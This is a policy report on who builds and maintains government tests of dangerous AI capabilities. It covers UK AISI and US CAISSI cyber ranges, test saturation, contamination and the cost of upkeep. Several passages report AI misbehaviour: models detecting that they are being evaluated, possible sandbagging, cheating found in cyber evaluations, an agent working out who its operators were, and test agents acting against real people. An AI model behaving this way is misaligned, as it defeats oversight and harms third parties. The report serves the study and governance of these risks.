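# Who should build and maintain government tests of dangerous AI capabilities, and can public agencies sustain them?

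## What government evaluation sets are and who keeps them now

In government evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities, public agencies test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause grave harm, such as attacking computer networks or making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The tests focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain and the United States announced testing bodies in 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one, renamed twice, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Governments have not agreed on which public body should write such tests, keep them secret where necessary and replace them as models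 improve.

### What an evaluation set contains

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of questions, tasks or simulated environments, with scoring rules, used to measure what an AI model can do. It also needs software to run it and, usually, a record of how people perform on the same tasks.

AISI keeps two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by AISI researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the method behind sets of this kind. The questions should resemble what a real user would ask and should not be answerable with a simple internet search. The writers attach guidance to each question that spells out what counts as correct, partly correct and wrong, and a second language model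 uses it to mark the answers, which run from 100 to 400 words and so can't be matched against an answer key. Refusals get their own grade, since a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. Staff run the set with Inspect, AISI's open-source software, and typically collect five answers to each question and average the grades. When a new AI system arrives, human experts grade about 50 of its answers per set to check that the automated grades still match their own.

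Evaluators interpret a model's score by comparing it with a human baseline. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on AISI's chemistry set and 38% on its biology set, so a model that gets half the biology questions right outperforms the specialists. By 2025 the best models exceeded the biology baseline by as much as 60%. But the comparison depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Experts with plenty of time and web access set a baseline close to the upper bound of human ability, while novices with little time show what an ordinary person could manage without the model. Pay also affects the baseline. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when participants earned a bonus per correct answer, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked hard and moved on.

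Showing that a model answers questions better than experts does not establish uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model's help than without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants. In one UK AISI study, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for a group that had only the internet. Few governments ask for this kind of evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, found uplift testing in only two places: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and AISI's own approach to evaluations.

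For computer attacks, AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring how well a model can attack. The institute first adapted public hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and too unlike real networks, so it started to build its own ranges, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to reach and extract protected data through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which allow partial credit (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The software that runs the test connects the model to ordinary security tools inside the simulation and limits how much text it may process.

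In July 2026 the British and American centres tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, on this range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole chain in one of ten attempts. That complete run shows that the full attack is within the model's reach, although the average alone suggests that it gets stuck halfway. The range is also easier to attack than a real network, because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a working path built in by its designers. UK AISI and CAISI (the American centre's name at the time) therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems to which the attacker already has access.

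### Five separate jobs

People who debate government testing often fail to distinguish five jobs. The first is writing the test. The second is the custodian's job of storing the test, controlling access to it and deciding when to replace it. The third is running the test on a model, which takes computing power and, for an unreleased model, the developer's cooperation. The fourth is setting the threshold, the result that counts as dangerous. The fifth is deciding how to respond to the result, which could mean a delay, a fix, a warning to other agencies, or nothing. One agency can do all five jobs, or a different body can do each.

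Custody is important but gets the least attention of the five. If test material enters a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score rises without any rise in ability. Custodians therefore maintain held-out tests, whose contents they keep secret from developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency in the Commerce Department, calls such data sequestered. Custodians must also watch for saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of their abilities.

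Different organizations may write and run a test. In the Kimi K3 assessment, besides the range, the two governments used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that Carnegie Mellon University wrote. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement "execution without design". Its example is the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI body, which ran tests that others had designed in joint exercises between national institutes. By contrast, researchers at Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any models. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence.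 The sample is small and the projects are very different from weapons testing, but any public body that writes a test and needs someone else's permission to run it would face the same dependence.

Thresholds are often missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted thirty legal and policy provisions that give a national authority the duty to evaluate, but found that most of these governments never address what passing a test would mean. The United States has a threshold for one field. Under Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), three departments develop and maintain a classified cyber benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

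The body that runs a test may have little say in the decisions that follow. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models. CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, attributed the decision to a contest among White House and cabinet officials in which the test results seemed to count for little.

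### Why a government would want its own tests

Developers already test their own models and know them better than any outsider, but the usual objection is that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating evaluation sets as public goods, like the measurement standards that NIST maintains, and for insulating them by law from the companies being tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that private outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A government may be able to negotiate better terms.

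Public ownership does not make a test independent. Under Adan and colleagues' definition, independent evaluators must be free to form and publish their own judgements, and must have the means to run and repeat tests and to keep doing so over time. A government that tests a model by agreement with its developer still relies on that developer for access. It may also rely on the developer for methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements with the American and British centres partly as a way for Microsoft to help strengthen evaluation methods.

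Classified knowledge gives a government a more distinctive advantage. A grader judging whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme must know what would help, and in some fields only people with security clearances do. Government experts can also say which attackers and methods are worth worrying about. At AISI, they review the harm scenarios that question writers work from, and they receive the results.

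Government tests also allow comparisons across companies. When developers test their own models with their own prompts and tools, the results cannot safely be compared. UK AISI and CAISI placed American and Chinese models on one scale, on which a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. They tested closed American models with safeguards switched off so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. The scale has weaknesses, and Kimi K3's position on it has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. Public testers do not always want to rank companies. AISI wrote in its trends report that it meant to show general progress rather than compare developers.

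### The bodies now involved

| Body | Its part in testing |
|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Leads unclassified tests of commercial models for national-security risks |
| NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division (US) | Tests general AI performance on sequestered data, for developers who volunteer |
| National Security Agency (US) | Sets the classified threshold for dangerous cyber capability |
| Department of Energy (US) | Contributes expertise from its national laboratories |
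| AISI (UK) | Writes, keeps and runs its own tests, and has no regulatory powers |
| EU AI Office | Has run tests that others designed |

The second row is easy to confuse with the first. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* is a new programme in a long-standing portfolio of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. It uses hidden test data, as dangerous-capability work does, but it measures how well models do useful tasks. The EU entry may soon need revision, because the European Commission has committed to fund its own evaluation capacity by 2027.

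### CAISSI and its place in government

The vice president announced the American centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role, evaluating models and acting as industry's point of contact in government, stayed more or less the same. The centre took its present name after an executive order in late September 2026 told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order as a change of language only.

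Sources differ on where CAISSI sits, but the description of it as part of NIST, which is itself part of the Commerce Department, is better supported. In December 2026 NIST still called it "NIST's Center" and issued its draft guidance under a NIST publication number. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but also mentions a "parent institute", whose head is also CAISSI's acting director. A Reuters report, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, calls it "a Commerce Department unit". An organisation chart that NIST (2026) presented in March shows the centre beside NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not under it.

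CAISSI still formally reports to the Commerce Secretary through NIST. In October, however, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

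CAISSI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it founded in November 2024 to pool expertise from across the government. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, joined at the start (PNNL, 2024). DataGuidance, a legal information service, lists the taskforce's fields as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This range is wider than the centre's own focus, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Taskforce members can take part in CAISSI's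 evaluations, and the centre passes findings to security agencies for their own use.

Access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. The earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public reporting and left out other frontier developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities. CAISI may try to break a model's safeguards, which a developer's terms of service would normally forbid, and it shares results with the developer in confidence. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also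 has separate research agreements with outside groups, such as the non-profit evaluator METR and the research institute RAND, that cover private evaluation sets and data.

In the same announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre reported completing more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total also includes evaluations done after release, so it does not show how many models were tested before the public could use them. NIST did not break the total down by company or type of risk. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website later that month without explanation. No law requires developers to sign such agreements or act on the centre's findings.

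## Why evaluation sets wear out and what replacing them takes

Early access to a model helps a government only if the government has a test that the model cannot already pass easily. Such tests now stay useful for months rather than years. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that frontier models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks that measure hacking skill. A test can also lose value because its contents leak into training data, its scoring contains mistakes, its tasks stop resembling real attacks, or models suspect that they are being tested.

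### How a test loses value

Evaluation sets saturate gradually. As models improve, the best ones score close to the maximum, and the differences between their scores shrink to within the margin of error. Once a model solves every problem, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. The hacking benchmark ExploitBench reached that point quickly. UK AISI and CAISI were still using it in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, and in September OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. OpenAI also reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

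Keeping tasks secret does not prevent saturation, since a sufficiently capable model can solve tasks it has never seen. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also saturated AISI's own suite of short hacking tasks already by May.

Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which measures programming ability rather than danger. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The problems and their fixes are public, so a developer that collects public code for training can easily collect the answers too. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and gave it up 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the set increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro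 instead.

The same set also had errors in its scoring. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI audited 27.6% of the set, choosing tasks that models often failed, to find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty checks that reject working code, which is at least 16% of the whole set, or about 82 tasks. A model that always wrote correct code, but didn't know the particular fix that the checks expect, could therefore score 84% or less, and the best models were already close to that.

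Errors of this kind matter little while models fail most tasks for lack of skill, but once scores are high, they account for much of the remaining failure. Contamination makes those scores harder to interpret, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass even a faulty check.

Tasks also go out of date as software makers patch flaws and defenders change their tools. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, describes a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model that scored 100% on the original scored 39.0% on the new version. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the older ones may have appeared in the training data. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to what the model could do against current software.

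An up-to-date task can still leave out what makes real attacks difficult. Ghanem said AISI abandoned public hacking puzzles partly because they represented defensive monitoring poorly. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it scored only 52% on evading detection, barely above its predecessor's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre drew a similar lesson from weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search government code for flaws. Its account, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

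An evaluation can also fail when its tasks are sound, because the model may suspect it is being tested. A capability score reflects what a model can do only if the model tries. A model that recognises a test could hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses such changes in behaviour. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

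Anthropic tried to measure whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, beyond merely considering it. It used tools that read a model's internal states and a judge that scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

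Neither figure shows a model hiding its skill at hacking or weapons work, but both make a low score hard to trust when the model suspects it is being tested. A high score is still informative if the model did not cheat, because holding back can only lower a score. Removing the clues that give a test away is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

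### Zero Energy

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version solved it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With both ranges solved, AISI needed harder ones and built a series of them in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency.

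The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the architecture. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a report that the NCSC's review found no complete path to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

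Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the test network, drawing on AISI's technical report. The network has three separate Windows account systems, for corporate staff, management and research. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials. It must recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research system, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

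Two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

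Press accounts differ on how long the attack took because they report different runs. The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but that was the model's fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of 15.4 hours better describes a typical attempt. The fastest run still matters because an attacker can start many copies of a model and needs only one to succeed.

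The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen models work this way on its ranges before. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the models "blew through them the first time we tested". AISI also judged that the results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its "Critical" category for cyber capability.

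These results have substantial caveats. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. No security team, human or automated, watched the network or responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users, ageing systems or cloud services, although most organisations now depend on the cloud.

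The range itself also contained an error that AISI's checks had missed. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's acknowledgement that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without credentials. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could have broken in from outside. The next version will correct the error and test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

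However, AISI called its findings a lower bound, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

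Zero Energy did show a clear jump in ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both of its successors succeeded every time. The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, but no longer in success rate. The range should also stay useful for testing weaker models. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that openly downloadable models trail the frontier by four to six months, and in July The Last Ones could still show how far Kimi K3 lagged behind models that had already completed it. But AISI can't use Zero Energy to find the upper limit of the best models' abilities, which is what it was built for.

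### The recurring work

Public agencies seldom publish what a test costs. AISI reports the hours and months its work takes rather than the money spent, and it covers some parts of the work much better than others.

Writing and review take the most specialist labour. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, from November 2024, says the institute's first test suites took "thousands of hours". Review needs its own budget because mistakes remain even when developers try to prevent them. SWE-bench Verified still had faulty tasks after OpenAI tried to remove them, and a specialist contractor, a government security agency and AISI's own staff all missed Zero Energy's router error.

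Human baselines become more expensive as tests get harder. A ten-minute question requires paying each person for ten minutes, but five experts attempting The Last Ones, at roughly 20 hours each, would need about 100 paid hours. The tasks that now challenge frontier models are longer still, so keeping the same number of human testers costs more with each new test. An agency can instead ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, but this makes the comparison less certain.

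Hosting tests has become more work since models became able to attack real systems. During a cyber evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed only around 1 October, after work by several AISI teams with support from the NCSC. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

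The exercise that went wrong was a routine maintenance task in which AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. A custodian needs to run the old and new tests on the same models, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from better models or from a different test. AISI can chart its hacking-puzzle results back to models from November 2022 only because those models were given comparable tests.

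Rescoring is cheap by comparison. In one study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 875 million tokens per model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, the study would cost at most about $2,000 per model.

The token limit needs revision from time to time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times as many tokens as AISI allows for a short task, and the institute has found that raising such limits changes the ability it measures. Whenever a custodian raises a limit, it has to rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

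Staff must also read transcripts of what the models did, because a recorded success does not always mean that the model did the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute has released software for searching and checking long transcripts, and another tool that saves computing costs by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

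Custodians also need evidence to decide when to retire a test, because keeping it too long produces scores that mean little and retiring it too early loses a usable comparison with older models. When scores on SWE-bench Verified levelled off, OpenAI audited about 138 of its tasks, published its reasons for dropping the test and named a replacement.

### What upkeep costs

The yearly cost of keeping a collection of tests current is

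**upkeep = sum over all tests of (build cost ÷ useful life in years) + yearly running costs.**

Build cost includes review, the human baseline and rescoring older models, because a replacement is not ready without them. Useful life is how long the agency can use the test to answer the question it was built for.

How long a test stays useful depends on how far its difficulty exceeds what current models can handle and on how fast models improve. AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. If the hardest task in a new set is eight times as long as the best model can manage, models will reach it after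 three doublings, which would take 24 months at the earlier rate and about 14 at the later one. To last 24 months at the later rate, the set would need tasks about 34 times as long as the best model can manage. Even that may not be enough, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

The example below covers a small portfolio of two cyber ranges, two question sets in chemistry and biology, and one suite of short hacking tasks. It assumes that staff and expert time costs $20,000 a month, or $125 an hour.

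| Input | From published figures | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Building a range | 5 months (Zero Energy) | 5 full-time staff |
| Human baseline for a range | 20 hours per expert (The Last Ones) | 5 experts |
| Writing a question set | 280 questions (AISI) | 6 hours per question, with review |
| Human baseline for a question set | – | 10 experts, 15 minutes per question |
| Short hacking tasks | 70 tasks (AISI) | 40 hours per task, with baseline |
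| Models tested each year | 16 (AISI's first year) | – |
| Model usage | 12 runs per range at $168; $2,000 for the short tasks | Same prices for every model; question sets cost nothing |
| Expert checks of automated grading | 50 answers per question set (AISI) | 10 minutes per answer |
| Hosting, containment and monitoring | – | 4 full-time staff |
| Rescoring at each replacement | – | 5 older models |

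Each range then costs $512,500, each question set $297,500 and the hacking suite $350,000. Rescoring five older models adds about $30,000, which brings the cost of replacing the whole portfolio to $2.0 million. Running costs are about $1.09 million a year, made up of $960,000 for hosting staff, $97,000 for model usage and $33,000 for expert checks.

| Useful life of every test | Replacement per year | Running costs | Yearly upkeep |
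|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $1.0 million | $1.09 million | $2.09 million |
| 12 months | $2.0 million | $1.09 million | $3.09 million |
| 6 months | $4.0 million | $1.09 million | $5.09 million |

When useful life falls from 24 months to six, replacement costs quadruple and the total rises about 2.4 times. The total depends most on the assumed size of the building team. If a range takes ten people instead of five, upkeep runs from $2.59 million to $7.09 million a year. The example leaves out secure buildings, classified work and laboratory studies of uplift, any of which could cost more than the items in the table.

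Tests will wear out at different speeds. If only the hacking tests' lifespan falls to six months and the question sets still last 24, upkeep costs about $4.2 million, so most of the increase comes from the hacking tests. The chemistry and biology sets may not last 24 months, because models had already passed the expert baseline in biology by 2025.

Staffing will probably limit the agency more than money. On these assumptions, replacing two ranges every two years takes the equivalent of two full-time builders, while replacing them every six months takes more than eight, all with skills that security companies and AI developers also want. The schedule is also tight. If a range takes five months to build and lasts six, the team has one month before it must start on the next. If useful life drops below five months, the agency has to begin each replacement before the current range goes into use.

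## The case for a civilian measurement agency

Building tests on this schedule is permanent work, and OpenAI and many members of Congress want CAISI to do it from inside NIST. They argue that NIST understands measurement, has no power over the companies whose models it tests, already has their trust, and can share its methods with outside researchers.

### Measurement without regulation

The main supporters in Congress sit on the House Science Committee, which in June 2026 voted 29–0 for a bill to establish the centre in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, and his co-sponsors include Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin. The committee oversees NIST, so its members are also defending an agency they know well.

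Obernolte sees the centre as a supplier of evaluations to the agencies that already oversee particular industries. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him calling the centre's evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". NIST would work out how to measure a model, and the regulators would decide what to allow. Chris Fall, who led the centre in May 2026, said in NIST's announcement of that month's agreements that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI".

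The failures of existing tests support this view. Faulty scoring, leaked answers, weak human baselines and results that can't be compared between old and new tests are all measurement problems, and a security agency would face them too. But an agency needs more than measurement skill to know which weapons questions to ask. Supporters also disagree about which of NIST's skills matter. In January Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee that he wanted the centre to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant writing standards. In July he told the same committee that the centre needed more resources for "the important work of testing and evaluation", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An agency that builds tests has to keep producing new ones, which it wouldn't have to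 do if it only wrote standards for how others should test.

The argument from neutrality is stronger. A company has less to fear from a tester that can't fine it or block a release, so it can more easily hand over unreleased models and versions without safeguards. Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the centre no regulatory powers and forbids any government to regulate a company on the basis of information that the company gave the centre. That protection also limits the centre's usefulness to regulators, who could adopt its methods but could not act on what a company had disclosed to it.

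An agency without regulatory powers can still have a stake in the results. The bill also requires the centre to ensure continued American leadership in AI, and Babin gave that leadership as one reason to support the bill in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. Because the centre also compares American models with Chinese ones, outsiders have a reason to want to check its comparisons, though this doesn't make them wrong. CAISSI has no enforcement powers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which has many and restricted exports of two Anthropic models in mid-2026. Developers that give CAISSI a model have to take this into account.

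### What OpenAI wants from CAISSI

The most practical argument for a civilian agency is that companies trust it, since testing before release depends on their consent. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House in June that NIST's experts had become a "trusted resource" for American AI companies (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a similar argument earlier that month, after Executive Order 14409 gave the classified cyber benchmark to other agencies. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he told Politico that OpenAI would press President Trump to hand the evaluation process to CAISI, which he said had the necessary "sophisticated testing" and a close relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lehane also worried that the order left companies unsure how closely the NSA would examine their models.

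OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. OpenAI would be one of the companies tested, and its plan protects its interests in several ways. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

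*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the plan of the same name, points out that because of the deadline, the requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity. Many of the measurement methods the centre needs do not exist yet, and it would develop them with the companies it measures. The critique also warns that Congress could override state laws long before the federal system works.

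OpenAI's plan would require developers to publish the centre's findings and explain how they responded, and developers would remain liable for severe harm. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory rules, including common testing protocols, for itself and its competitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Anthropic's June proposal goes further and would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests. The two companies therefore disagree about how much power a tester should have, and OpenAI supports CAISI as a tester that could not block releases.

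### Sharing methods with outsiders

A civilian agency can also publish its work, which lets researchers find its mistakes and build on its methods. Budd argued that open findings benefit "the entire research ecosystem", and cited the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe products. In March 2026 the centre also joined the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

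This advantage has weakened since June, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls the change censorship of a civilian body with a public mission. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still came out in July, but in November an Associated Press story on ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A civilian agency canZ publish its work, but its civilian status doesn't guarantee that it will. Obernolte's bill would let the director decide whether to publish evaluations.

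### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST already has a small working example of neutral testing on hidden data. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISSI, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes AITE as a source of exclusive data for grading models. The first purpose listed in the programme's road map (NIST, 2026) is to "serve as a neutral 3rd party" that hosts tests.

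In the programme, a data provider contributes an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model that can connect to NIST's software. NIST runs the model on the hidden data, scores the answers and publishes the results. The data provider learns how leading models handle its task without having to run an evaluation, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data and scoring rules. Developers never receive the data, so they can't train on them.

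A public leaderboard will show each model's name, its score on each task and the uncertainty in that score. NIST also names the organisation that submitted the model, and plans to update its summary reports at least once a year. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three starting tasks, none of which tests a dangerous capability:

| Task | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control: a basic step in operating tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's answers and the correct values |
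| Human genome variant curation: a basic step in checking where a person's DNA differs from a reference | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition: spotting emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which usually weighs missed events against false alarms |

In all three, the model receives text and images and replies in text. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve, which should delay saturation if it can add them quickly enough.

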